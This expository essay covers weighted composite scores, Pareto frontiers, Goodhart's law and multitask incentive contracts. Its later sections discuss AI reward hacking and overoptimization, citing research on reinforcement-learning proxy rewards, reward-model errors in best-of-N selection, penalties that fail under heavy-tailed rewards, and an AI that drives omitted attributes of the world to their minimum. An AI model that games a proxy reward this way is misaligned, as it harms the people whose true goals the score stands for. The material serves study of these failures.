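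Rank weights put the Volvo first, and choosing it lost nothing. Equal weights agreed better with the club's ranking of all 24 cars, with a rank correlation of 0.77 compared with 0.70 for rank weights, but they led to a worse choice. This supports McClelland's point that overall agreement is the wrong test for a decision.

Rank weights are a good default, but they don't always pick the best option. The results were more mixed when Newman sorted the cars into three price bands. Rank weights chose well in the upper two bands, but below $5,000 they picked the AMC Matador, with 53 club points, over the Datsun 610, with 58. Equal weights picked a car with the most points in both bands below $6,000, though in one band it was tied, and they lost value only among the expensive cars.

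### More than two criteria

With more criteria, the losses that offset a gain on one can be spread over several others, so each pair conflicts less. In McClelland's simulations, the average correlation between criteria on a frontier with k criteria was close to −1/(k − 1), almost regardless of how severe the trade-off was. That is −0.33 for four criteria and −0.14 for eight. Strict selection on a sum approaches the same limit.

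The negative correlation between criteria is only an average, and two criteria can rise together as long as another falls. A Massachusetts school board compared six ways of dividing a fixed budget among language arts, mathematics, science and social studies. The correlations between pairs of subjects ranged from −0.96 to +0.73, with a mean of −0.33.

Equal weights are not safer when pairs of criteria conflict less. Suppose one criterion deserves 70 percent of the weight and the others share the rest equally. On the many-criterion version of the quarter circle, where the squares of all the criteria add up to 1, equal weights keep 93 percent of the attainable value with two criteria, 69 percent with four and 50 percent with eight. In the case from the first section, where half the criteria deserve three times the weight of the others, equal weights keep 89 percent whether there are two criteria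 or fifty. Adding criteria makes the weights matter less in a positively correlated pool, as Wilks proved, but not on this frontier.

### Do ordinary weights still agree?

Wilks's theorem assumes that the criteria correlate positively and that people choose their weights independently. Krieger and Green (1996), in *Linear Composites in Multiattribute Judgment and Choice*, extended the theorem to criteria with zero or negative correlations and called its conclusion "highly robust". They found that two composites correlate negatively only when both assumptions fail badly at the same time.

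This is compatible with McClelland's result, because a correlation can be above zero and still too low to be useful. When two people draw their weights independently from the same distribution, the average correlation between their scores cannot be negative, because it equals the variance of the average standardized score. If each person draws the weight on the first criterion at random between 0 and 1, for example, the average correlation between their scores is 0.91 when the criteria correlate at 0.5, but only 0.20 when the criteria correlate at −0.93.

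An outright reversal requires opposed weights as well as opposed criteria, as in the first section's example of two 3:1 scores that favor opposite criteria. People who disagree about what matters may well choose opposed weights, so it isn't safe to assume that the weights in a dispute are independent.

An experiment with 70 people also suggests that weights only need to be roughly right, though equal weights may not be good enough. *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights* compared several methods for estimating how much each person cared about each criterion. The methods produced systematically different weights, but on average they predicted people's judgments about equally well, except for equal weighting, which did clearly worse.

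### Frontiers that bulge outward or bend inward

McClelland's curves bulge away from the origin when a is above 1. When a is below 1, they bend toward it, and a weighted sum behaves very differently.

On a graph of two criteria, points with the same composite score lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximizing the score means sliding that line outward until it touches the last available option. If the frontier bulges outward, the line can touch it partway along, at an option that scores fairly well on both criteria. A small change in the weights then tilts the line slightly and moves the highest-scoring option a short distance along the frontier.

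If the frontier bends inward, the last point the line touches is one of the frontier's ends. At a = 0.5, the balanced option has only 0.25 on each criterion, so its equal-weight score is 0.25. Each end has 1 on one criterion and 0 on the other, so its score is 0.5. The balanced option loses under any other weights too, because it lies below the straight line joining the two ends, and no point on that line scores higher than the better end.

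The winner then has everything on one criterion and nothing on the other, which is the most extreme form of neglect. As the weights change, the winner stays at one end until it jumps to the other. McClelland left these frontiers out of the main analysis because a choice between two extremes hardly needs a decision aid. They are the most dangerous case for anyone who only maximizes the sum, because the score doesn't show that a balanced option was available.

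Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, tried 99 weights, from 0.01 to 0.99, on one frontier of each shape. Lower scores were better. On the inward-bending frontier, the weighted sum was lowest at one of the ends for every weight. The balanced design lost even with equal weights, because it scored about 0.56 on each criterion, while the ends averaged 0.50 across the two.

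The weighted sum did find compromises on the outward-bulging frontier, but only for weights that suit the curve's slope. Going by the slopes of that curve, a weight between about 0.25 and 0.73 on the first criterion gives a mixed winner, and a weight outside that range gives a winner at one end of the frontier.

*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) sets out the two parts of the general result. The best option under all-positive weights is always undominated. But every undominated option is the best under some weights only if the frontier has no inward bends, because no weighted sum can select the options in those bends.

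Experts rated 80 handgun bullets for the Denver police on how well each stopped an attacker and how well it avoided fatal injury. McClelland calculated that only three could have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. With each criterion scaled from 0 to 1, these scored (0, 1), (0.28, 0.86) and (1, 0). None of them would dominate a bullet at (0.6, 0.45), but that bullet could never win because it would fall below the line joining the last two.

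The best option can also change abruptly with a small change in the weights. When the weight on stopping power is between 0.33 and 0.54, the bullet at (0.28, 0.86) has the highest sum. Just above 0.54, the bullet at (1, 0) does, and the rating for avoiding fatal injury drops from 0.86 to 0. If the right weight on stopping power were 0.7, choosing with equal weights would achieve only 65 percent of the attainable value.

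A perfectly straight frontier is the borderline case. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) shows that every option on it ties at one exceptional weighting. Any other weighting selects an option at one end, so the weighted sum never singles out a compromise.

All this assumes that the optimizer finds the best option overall. An optimizer that stops at a local best, where no small change improves the weighted sum, can settle on an inward-bending part of a frontier, according to *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026).

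### Slack before the frontier

An optimizer rarely starts on the frontier. While it is well inside, it has slack, meaning that some changes would improve every criterion at once. Suppose it starts at 0.2 on the first criterion and 0.4 on the second, with the quarter circle as the frontier and weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If it can move equally easily in any direction, the weighted sum rises fastest when the first criterion gains three times as much as the second.

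| Stage | First criterion | Second criterion | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Arrival at the frontier | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Highest score | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.79 |

Both criteria rise until the optimizer reaches the frontier. From there it can raise the first only by lowering the second, which ends below its starting value. The last part of the optimization adds 0.04 to the score and lowers the second criterion by 0.28. Somebody who watched only the early progress would have concluded that the two criteria rise together.

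Slack also helps explain why criteria correlate positively in ordinary data. Imagine many producers who each favor a somewhat different mix of two criteria and get only part of the way to the quarter-circle frontier. If their directions spread evenly over 45 degrees around the balanced mix, and the fraction of the way they get varies evenly from 0 to 1, the criteria correlate at 0.65, because the producers differ mostly in efficiency, which raises both criteria. If they all then reach the frontier without changing their mix, nobody neglects either criterion or gets worse on it, yet the correlation across producers falls to −0.98, because only the differences in mix remain.

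In *What Is Strategy?* (1996), the business scholar Michael Porter describes a similar change in 1980s manufacturing. Manufacturers that adopted rapid changeovers from Japan cut costs and made their products more distinctive at the same time. Managers had believed that fewer defects meant higher costs, but that trade-off came from inefficient operations, so it disappeared as firms moved toward the frontier.

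A criterion can fall before the search reaches the frontier if another criterion responds much more strongly to the same changes. *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization* (2019) explains that some direction improves every criterion unless a point already meets a basic condition for being on the frontier. But the direction that raises the weighted sum fastest may not improve them all. Suppose each turn of dial A adds 4 to the first criterion and subtracts 1 from the second, while each turn of dial B adds 1 to the second only. The equal-weight sum rises fastest when A turns three times as far as B. Three turns of A and one of B add 12 to the first criterion but lower the second by 2, whereas one turn of A and two of B would raise both.

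Reinforcement learning trains software to earn a numerical reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked out when training on a proxy reward also raises the true reward. They described each way of behaving by how often the software takes each action in each situation. Both rewards are then weighted sums of these frequencies, and the achievable frequencies fill a region with flat sides. If the directions in which the two rewards rise fastest are less than 90 degrees apart, and training starts inside the region, following the proxy's direction raises the true reward until training reaches a side. Training then has to move along that side, and the true reward may fall.

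The same geometry applies when the proxy is a composite score and the true reward is any one of its criteria. In small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments, so reaching a boundary does not always cause a loss. Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for stopping early, which requires an upper bound on the angle between the two rewards. Stopping early prevented every drop but lost an average of between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment.

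Image generators show such conflicts too, although the evidence that their scores first improve together is weaker. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that several quality scores can improve together while a model is far from the frontier, but that near it, raising one lowers another. They trained a generator on a single score for how well its images matched the text. After 400 steps, that score had risen 7.3 percent and a related one 6.2 percent, while two scores that predict human preference had fallen 2.8 and 4.4 percent. The preference scores had barely moved after 100 steps and did not rise before falling. Training on one score gives the others no weight, so training on a sum that included them might have delayed their decline.

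## Extreme scores: noise, unequal spread and unfamiliar cases

An applicant's exceptional total may come evenly from both criteria or almost entirely from one. Which is more likely depends on how the criteria vary among applicants, especially how often each one takes extreme values.

### Which criterion a high total comes from

Suppose the criteria are jointly normal with a mean of 0, and S is their sum. As in the derivation of the cut-off formula, we can split any criterion xᵢ into a multiple of S and a remainder that is independent of S:

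xᵢ = bS + remainder, where b = Cov(xᵢ, S) / Var(S)

The remainder averages 0 whatever the total is, so among people with a total of s, the criterion averages

E[xᵢ | S = s] = s · Cov(xᵢ, S) / Var(S)

The covariances of all the criteria with S add up to Var(S), so the fractions add up to 1, and each is one criterion's share of the total. (In a weighted sum, the share is the fraction times the criterion's weight.)

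Take two independent criteria with equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 3. Their sum has a variance of 1 + 9 = 10 and a standard deviation of 3.16, so a total two standard deviations above the mean is 6.32 points above it. On average, the first criterion contributes 0.63 of those points and the second contributes 5.69. The second has three times the spread but contributes nine times as much, because each criterion's share is proportional to the square of its spread. About a quarter of the people with this total are below average on the first criterion.

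Standardizing the criteria removes this imbalance, but unequal weights bring it back. If two standardized, uncorrelated criteria have weights of 3 and 1, the first again contributes nine times as much to the total as the second.

Correlation between the criteria also changes their shares. If the two criteria in the example correlate at 0.5, the first supplies 19 percent of the total instead of 10, and it averages 1.39 among people whose totals are two standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation is below −1/3, the first criterion's share is negative, so people with high totals tend to be below average on it.

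### Measurement error as one more component

A test score is partly ability and partly luck, and luck enters the formula like any other component of the sum. Suppose ability has a standard deviation of 1 and luck an independent one of 0.5. Ability then supplies, on average, 1/1.25, or 80 percent, of the score. Students who score 2 have an average ability of 1.6 and average luck of 0.4.

This shortfall is the regressional Goodhart effect. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls it the most fundamental of the Goodhart effects, because every inexact measure has it. It is also fairly harmless because ability still rises with score, even though the gap between them widens. The highest scorer therefore has the highest expected ability.

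Errors often depend on the thing being measured. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart’s law*, worked out the normal case. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b, and their covariance is c, then options scoring above a very high cut-off m have an average true value of about

m(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

This is the share formula again, since a + c is the goal's covariance with the score and a + b + 2c is the score's variance. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps a + c positive. Without that assumption, a strongly negative c could make the goal fall as the score rises, as with the first criterion above.

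The correlation between goal and score among those selected still goes to zero, but slowly. In the ability example it is 0.89 among all students, 0.53 among the top 1 percent and 0.35 among the top one in a million. Average ability in that last group is 4.4 standard deviations above the mean. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign because the winners keep getting better even as the score stops distinguishing among them.

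Adding criteria reduces this kind of error as a share of the sum's variance. Suppose error makes up 20 percent of the variance of each measured criterion, the errors are independent, and the measured criteria correlate at 0.5. Error then makes up 13 percent of the variance of a two-criterion sum and less than 4 percent of a ten-criterion sum.

### Why the tails come apart

Tennis players with the fastest serves are very good but not the very best, even though the best players also serve fast. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) explains why this pattern is so common. It can occur without trade-offs such as practising the serve at the expense of the rest of the game, although such trade-offs exist.

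Lewis imagines that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and normally distributed. Suppose 10 people are 4 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence and about 500 are 3 above it. To reach a combined score of 5, people in the first group need conscientiousness of at least +1, which one or two of the 10 will have, while people in the second need at least +2, which about 11 of the 500 will have. The richest person is therefore likely to come from the larger group, although the smarter group is richer on average.

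The same reasoning applies to two correlated criteria. Among 1,000 applicants, the highest test score is about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If test scores and grades correlate at 0.5, that applicant's expected grades are 1.62 above the mean, and about 50 applicants have better grades than that. Even at a correlation of 0.9, one or two others would be expected to do better. (Lewis describes a predictor on which +4 implies +2 as having an R-square of 0.5. It is the correlation that is 0.5, so R-square is only 0.25.)

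Despite these effects, higher test scores still go with higher grades at every level, and the correlation is still 0.23 among the top tenth by test score alone. Similarly, Lewis points out that a player who is 6'11" is still likely to be better at basketball than one who is 6'4". The negative correlations found earlier come from selecting on the sum, where a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on the other.

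In *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, Alexander (2018) applied the idea to happiness, which combines correlated things such as positive emotions and a sense of meaning. People who weight these differently can agree about ordinary lives but disagree about who is happiest. When the criteria are normally distributed, such weightings differ more in whom they rank highest than in how good those people are, as in the admissions example.

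### Heavy tails

So far every criterion has followed a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. Of the people at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1 percent are at least 5 above it. If the chance of exceeding x instead falls as 1/x³, 51 percent of the cases above 4 are also above 5. This second distribution has a heavy tail, which means that the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Incomes are a familiar example.

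Heavy tails change which combination of scores is most likely to produce an extreme total. Suppose two independent criteria have probability densities proportional to exp(−xᶜ) for large x, and their sum is t. The most likely combination is the one with the smallest x₁ᶜ + x₂ᶜ. For c = 2, which gives normal tails, that is an even split. A total of 6 is about 66 million times as likely to come from 3 + 3 as from 6 + 0. For c = 0.5, which gives heavy tails, a total of 100 is about 60 times as likely to come from 100 + 0 as from 50 + 50. The switch happens at c = 1. The curves of equal probability have the same shapes as McClelland's frontiers, which also switch from favoring a compromise to favoring the ends when the exponent drops below 1.

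Kwa and Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, used this contrast to ask when selecting on a flawed measure stops helping at all. The measure is V + X, the true value plus an independent error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give exact conditions. Write F̄(t) for the chance that a variable exceeds t. As the cut-off rises, the average true value of the selected options returns to that of the whole pool if

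- V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential, meaning that the sum of two independent copies of X is, in the limit, twice as likely as a single copy to exceed t;
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail, so that tᵖ F̄_V(t) / F̄_X(t) goes to zero for some p above 1.

The second condition expresses the all-or-nothing pattern. A very large sum of two such errors nearly always comes from one huge error, and there are two chances to get one. The error's tail is also so flat far out that a point or two of true value hardly changes an option's chance of clearing the cut-off. The options that clear it therefore have ordinary true values and enormous errors.

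For example, suppose V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the chance that X exceeds x falls as 1/x³. Options scoring above 10 have an average score of about 15, of which only 0.3 is true value. Among options scoring above 100, the true value averages 0.03. If V and X were both normal with equal spread, options scoring above 10 would get about 5 from each.

The opposite result holds when the error's tail is light enough that F̄_X(t + 1) / F̄_X(t) goes to zero as t grows, as it does for a normal error. The average true value among the selected then rises without limit, provided the true value itself has no upper limit. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for the bad case, as one comment on the post objected, because the outcome is only as bad as not selecting and, with independent errors, cannot be worse.

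*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines the correlation between goal and measure among the top scorers. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the correlation is exactly zero above a certain cut-off, and stricter selection no longer changes the average goal. If the error follows a power law, with a tail that falls like 1/x³ for example, the correlation becomes negative as the cut-off rises, then returns to zero. An option with a low true value needs a larger error to clear the cut-off, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the more it tends to overshoot. The highest scores therefore go disproportionately to the worse options.

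They conclude from this that, as a rule of thumb, the fraction selected should be no smaller than the ratio of the error's spread to the goal's. For a measure that correlates with the goal at 0.9, that means keeping at least the top 49 percent. The rule is too strict to apply generally. In their own example with power-law tails on both goal and error, it would stop selection at one in 256, but the harm begins only at about one in four million.

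### Errors that spread more for some options than others

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extended these results to goals with a best possible value. It studied best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers, a second model scores them, and the answer with the highest score is kept. The table applies the paper's limits to a true value spread evenly from −1.73 to 1.73, with a standard deviation of 1. In the first three rows, the error also has a standard deviation of 1 and doesn't depend on the true value.

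| Error | Average true value of the winner as N grows without limit |
|---|---|
| Normal | 1.73 |
| Laplace (exponential tails on both sides) | 1.05 |
| Student's t (power-law tails) | 0 |
| Normal, but with the widest spread among the worst options | −1.73 |

The last row is the most surprising because it involves no heavy tails. Whether an option reaches a very high score depends mostly on how many standard deviations of error it needs, and the options with the widest errors need the fewest. A higher true value reduces that number only slightly. In the worst case in simulations with up to 512 candidates, the winner's true value was lower than that of a randomly chosen option. The score had a rank accuracy of 0.83 in one of the failing cases, so ranking options well overall does not prevent this failure.

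A comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives a milder example. True value is normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2, except for options more than one standard deviation from the average in either direction, which have no error at all. Making the measure more accurate for the best options ruins the result, because they lose the lucky errors that would lift them over a very high cut-off. The average true value of the winners levels off at 1. (The comment puts the limit at 0, but among the options with errors, those near 1 have the best chance of clearing the bar.)

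Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat correct and incorrect answers as two groups with normally distributed scores. If incorrect answers have a lower mean μ but a wider spread σ, they catch up at roughly

n = exp[ (μ_correct − μ_incorrect)² / 2(σ_incorrect − σ_correct)² ]

If the means are one point apart, that is about 7 answers when the spreads are 1 and 1.5, and about 3,000 when they are 1 and 1.25. A modest difference in spread can therefore determine whether the problem shows up in practice.

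So far, measurements of real scoring models are fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues used one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Gui and colleagues tested learned scoring models on several kinds of checkable problem and found that failures at the top of the score range were rare and occurred only in coding problems. They also warn that results from a pool of a given size cannot show what would happen with a larger one.

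Training a model on a heavy-tailed score is riskier than picking the best of n answers. Developers often penalize a model for departing from its original behavior, but Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when scores are heavy-tailed. If a model produces answers scoring above t with probability c/t, its average score rises by about c, while the measured departure shrinks toward zero as t grows. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), best-of-n selection avoids the severe form of this problem for a class of tails that excludes power laws, because the highest score rises only as a power of log n.

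### Boundaries and unfamiliar cases

The best basketball player is rarely the tallest, which is a regressional effect. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk. This is an extremal effect, because the usual relation between height and basketball ability does not hold for someone that tall.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. In one, the measure rests on a simplified relation that was accurate enough for the cases observed, such as a straight line fitted to a short piece of a curve. In the other, a different process takes over. For example, wind speed stops following its usual relation to height once you go above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. In both, selection moves toward cases where the old relation fails.

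Garrabrant's example requires no error or change in mechanism. Suppose a proxy and a true value are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, but only points inside a circle are possible. We draw many points and keep the one with the highest proxy value. For a circle of radius 3, the average true value of the point we keep is as follows.

| Highest proxy found | Average true value at that proxy |
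|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.71 |
| 2.0 | 0.87 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 2.9 | 0.31 |
| 3.0 | 0 |

At first, a higher proxy brings a higher true value because the two are correlated. Near the edge, the circle forces the true value toward 0 as the proxy rises further. Finding a proxy above 2.9 takes about 15,000 draws on average, so anyone who tried only a few dozen would see little sign of this decline. With a correlation of 0.9, the true value would peak higher but still fall to 0, since the only possible point with a proxy of 3 has a true value of 0.

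El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose developers underestimate how much its content changes the user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the developers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. The version that scored highest on the developers' measure had an actual satisfaction score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

Manheim and Garrabrant's other two categories involve acting on the system. Causal effects arise when an intervention changes the relation between the measure and the goal, and adversarial effects arise when other people respond to the measure in pursuit of their own aims, including by going after easy points. In one of their causal examples, a teacher trains general test-taking skill, which raises scores on two correlated tests. Suppose the tests correlate at 0.5, and this skill accounts for 0.2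 of the variance of each. If training makes all students equally skilled, the correlation falls to 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38, although nobody does worse on either test.

### From one proxy to a sum of criteria

Manheim and Garrabrant discuss a single measure and remark in a footnote that several measures follow similar dynamics. This is right for measurement error, because the errors in a composite score add up to one error, but the criteria themselves need more careful treatment.

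The theorems apply to a composite if we treat one criterion as V and the rest of the sum as X. They then describe how much of an extreme total comes from that criterion. But the rest of the sum isn't an error if the university wants those qualities too. If the weights exactly match what it values, an applicant who earned the total on the test alone is as good as one who earned it evenly. Selecting on the sum may neglect grades, but that is a failure only if the university wanted something the sum leaves out, such as a minimum standard in both.

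The theorems also assume that the criteria are independent, but criteria usually correlate. The result then depends on which part of the criteria has the heaviest tail. Suppose each criterion is the sum of a common ability and a part specific to that criterion. If one specific part has the heaviest tail, extreme totals come from that criterion, and the others stay near their average. If the common ability has the heaviest tail, extreme totals come from extraordinary ability, and all the criteria are high together. This second case resembles the one in which El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that the correlation between goal and measure approaches 1, because the goal's tail was heavier than the error's. Another comment on Kwa and Thomas's post mentions elliptical distributions, in which all the criteria share their extremes. The share formula holds exactly for these distributions, however heavy the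 tails, as long as the variances are finite.

Goodhart results also concern the correlation between the goal and the measure, while decorrelation concerns the correlation between two criteria. For two independent normal criteria with equal weights, each criterion still correlates with the total at 0.30 among the top 1 percent of totals, while the criteria correlate with each other at −0.82.

Many composite scores can't have heavy tails because they are built from criteria with a maximum, such as exam marks or rubric items. A heavy tail is possible when a score includes an open-ended criterion, such as income or citation counts. Standardizing that criterion changes its scale but not the shape of its tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that an average is as heavy-tailed as its heaviest-tailed part, so adding more criteria doesn't help much either. Capping the open-ended criterion or taking its logarithm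 would help more.

Boundaries also affect bounded criteria, but adding the criteria together gives some protection. If both quantities in Garrabrant's circle are criteria, its edge is McClelland's quarter-circle frontier, where any positive weights select an option with some of each quantity. The second quantity falls to 0 only if the score leaves it out.

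## Producing a score: why effort goes to the cheapest criteria

So far, the score has mostly been a way to pick from existing options. An applicant who knows how the university computes it can also decide what to work on, and so change the numbers that go into it.

Suppose a student has 10 spare hours a week, and the university gives a point on the test the same weight as a point in grades. Each weekly hour of test preparation raises the test score by one point, but raising grades by one point takes four weekly hours of coursework. To raise both equally, the student would spend 2 hours on the test and 8 on coursework, gaining 2 points on each for a total of 4. If the student spent all 10 hours on the test, the total would rise by 10 points, with no improvement in grades.

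An hour of work adds w/c points to the composite score, where w is the criterion's weight and c is the number of hours it takes to raise that criterion by one point. This rate is 1 for the test and 1/4 for grades, so each hour moved from coursework to test practice adds three quarters of a point. Since each point takes as many hours as the one before it, the student keeps moving hours until none are left in coursework.

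With these amounts of effort per point, changing the weights either has no effect or moves all of the student's effort from one criterion to the other. If the university tripled the weight on grades, the student would still ignore them. Once grades count for more than four times as much as the test, the student drops the test and gains 2.5 points on grades instead.

### When each further point costs more

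Usually the first few points are easier to gain than the next few. Suppose that gaining x points takes cx²/2 hours, with c still 1 for the test and 4 for grades. A little more of the criterion then costs cx hours per point, which starts near zero and rises steadily. The student does best when the last hour spent on each criterion brings the same gain in the score:

w₁/(c₁x₁) = w₂/(c₂x₂)

The gain on each criterion is therefore proportional to its weight divided by its cost factor. With equal weights, the student gains 4 points on the test in 8 hours and 1 point on grades in 2 hours. The total is 5 points, whereas gaining 2 on each would total 4.

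How lopsided the result is depends on how quickly costs rise. The table replaces the cost cx²/2 with the more general cxᵖ/p, which rises more steeply when p is larger.

| Cost curve | Best division (test, grades) | Total | Balanced division | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (constant cost) | (10, 0) | 10 | (2, 2) | 4 |
| p = 1.5 | (5.8, 0.4) | 6.2 | (2.1, 2.1) | 4.2 |
| p = 2 | (4, 1) | 5 | (2, 2) | 4 |
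| p = 3 | (2.7, 1.4) | 4.1 | (1.8, 1.8) | 3.6 |

When each additional point takes more effort than the last, the frontier bulges outward and the student neglects grades less, but still favors the test. For any p above 1, the test gains 4^(1/(p − 1)) times as much as grades, a ratio that is always greater than 1. The student also benefits less from neglecting grades when the effort per point rises steeply. At p = 3, the lopsided division beats the balanced one by only 12 percent.

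With quadratic costs (p = 2), any change in the weights changes the gains. Weights of 3 to 1 in favor of the test lead to gains of 4.4 on the test and 0.4 in grades. Weights of 3 to 1 in favor of grades lead to gains of 2.5 and 1.9, so grades gain about five times as much as under the first weights. In the original applicant pool, scores under the two sets of weights correlated at 0.85. To get balanced gains, the university would have to set the weights in proportion to the costs, at 4 to 1 in favor of grades, even if it values both criteria equally.

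If every student has the same hours and costs, all of them neglect grades equally, so the correlation between the criteria stays the same, as in the first section's example of test practice. (Students with more hours to spend would gain more on both.)

### Tasks that compete for attention

Economists have studied this problem mainly as a question of how to pay people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics thought they would drop whatever the tests didn't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking, to focus on the basic skills being tested.

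In the model, an employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. The worker puts effort into each task until a little more would cost them as much as it pays. Suppose that the employer can measure basic skills exactly and higher-order thinking not at all. The best rate for basic skills is then

α = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task and the unmeasured task, respectively. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ comes from the worker's cost function and gives the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. The employer should therefore pay the value of the measured effort minus the value of the unmeasured effort it displaces.

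If a unit of either kind of teaching is worth 1 and the two don't interact, the best rate is 1. If each unit of test preparation displaces half a unit of the other teaching, the best rate is 0.5. But the two may also help each other, as when a class with solid basic skills is easier to teach to reason. If each unit of basic teaching brings half a unit of the other with it, the best rate is 1.5, and rewarding the measured task reduces neglect of the unmeasured one. The critics' argument therefore depends on the tasks being rivals for the teacher's time. (The formula also assumes that teachers do some of the unmeasured work without extra pay. If the measurement contains error, a worker who dislikes risk should get a rate closer to zero.)

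In the extreme case, the tasks all draw on the same attention and the worker doesn't mind how it is divided. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful and courteous, and a job done without any care is worthless. The builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and divide it as the owner asks, but even the smallest bonus for finishing on time moves all of the effort to speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract therefore contains no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk and the owner can measure completion perfectly.

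This all-or-nothing result, like the student's, depends on extra work never getting harder. If each further hour of hurrying tired the builder more than the last, a small bonus would cause only a small shift. But the direction of the shift holds more generally. An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by paying less for whatever competes with it, but if nobody can measure the task, the employer can only do the second.

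Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains as evidence that companies act on this. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales and kept the rest. Managers of almost identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. They argue that a manager with a strong sales bonus would let the restaurant's long-term value decline, while a franchisee bears that loss personally. The chains may have had other reasons for these arrangements.

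### Why correlation is a poor guide to a good incentive

People usually justify a measure by how well it correlates with the goal. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) instead describes performance measures by their distortion and risk. Roughly, a measure is distorted if it draws effort to the wrong tasks, and risky if it varies for reasons the worker can't control.

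Distortion has a simple geometry. Suppose that a unit of effort on each of two tasks adds f₁ and f₂ to the goal, and g₁ and g₂ to the measure, and that effort e on a task costs the worker e²/2. A worker paid by the measure puts in effort proportional to g₁ and g₂, while the employer would like effort proportional to f₁ and f₂. If the employer sets the best possible rate and risk plays no part, the share of the attainable net value that they get is

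(f₁g₁ + f₂g₂)² / [(f₁² + f₂²)(g₁² + g₂²)]

The employer gets a share of the attainable value equal to the squared cosine of the angle between the measure's weights and the tasks' true weights. If both tasks matter equally and the measure weights them 3 to 1, that share is 80 percent. If the measure counts only one task, the share is 50 percent.

The formula does not include the correlation between the measure and the goal in existing data. In the original applicant pool, the test alone correlates at 0.87 with the sum of test scores and grades, so it is a good stand-in for the sum when the university is choosing among applicants. But if test scores and grades take the same effort to raise, rewarding the test alone achieves only half of what rewarding both would. Effort spent on tricks that raise only the test score does nothing for the goal, whatever the correlation was beforehand.

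A measure can also correlate weakly with the goal and still direct effort perfectly. If a score is skill plus a great deal of luck, practice raises skill and score by the same amount. People may dislike having their reward depend so much on luck, but the luck gives them no reason to practise the wrong thing. So the evidence that equal weights predict about as well as the best weights does not show that they would work equally well as incentives.

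### Left out, or merely expensive

Many objectives leave out something that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a machine that optimizes some of the things a person cares about and knows nothing of the rest. They make four main assumptions:

- the person's utility rises with every attribute of the world, and the machine's objective rises with every attribute that it includes;
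- all attributes draw on shared resources, so that having more of one uses up room that another could have had;
- each attribute has a lowest possible level;
- the machine keeps going until its objective approaches the highest value possible.

If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest level. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an included attribute. That would improve the objective, so the process could not have converged.

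This result alone doesn't show that the person ends up worse off, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition under which that follows. Full optimization can push the person to or below any given level of utility, however low, if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is guaranteed for every incomplete objective exactly when the states that are both feasible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than that level.

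The condition fails, for example, when two attributes can add up to at most 10 and the person cares only about their sum. A machine told to raise the first attribute can take from the second forever, and the person loses nothing. The condition holds if, among other things, the value of each attribute per unit of resource keeps shrinking toward zero as the attribute grows. In that case, trades that were worthwhile at first eventually become harmful.

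Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. When the system optimizes only the first two, utility rises, then levels off and drops.

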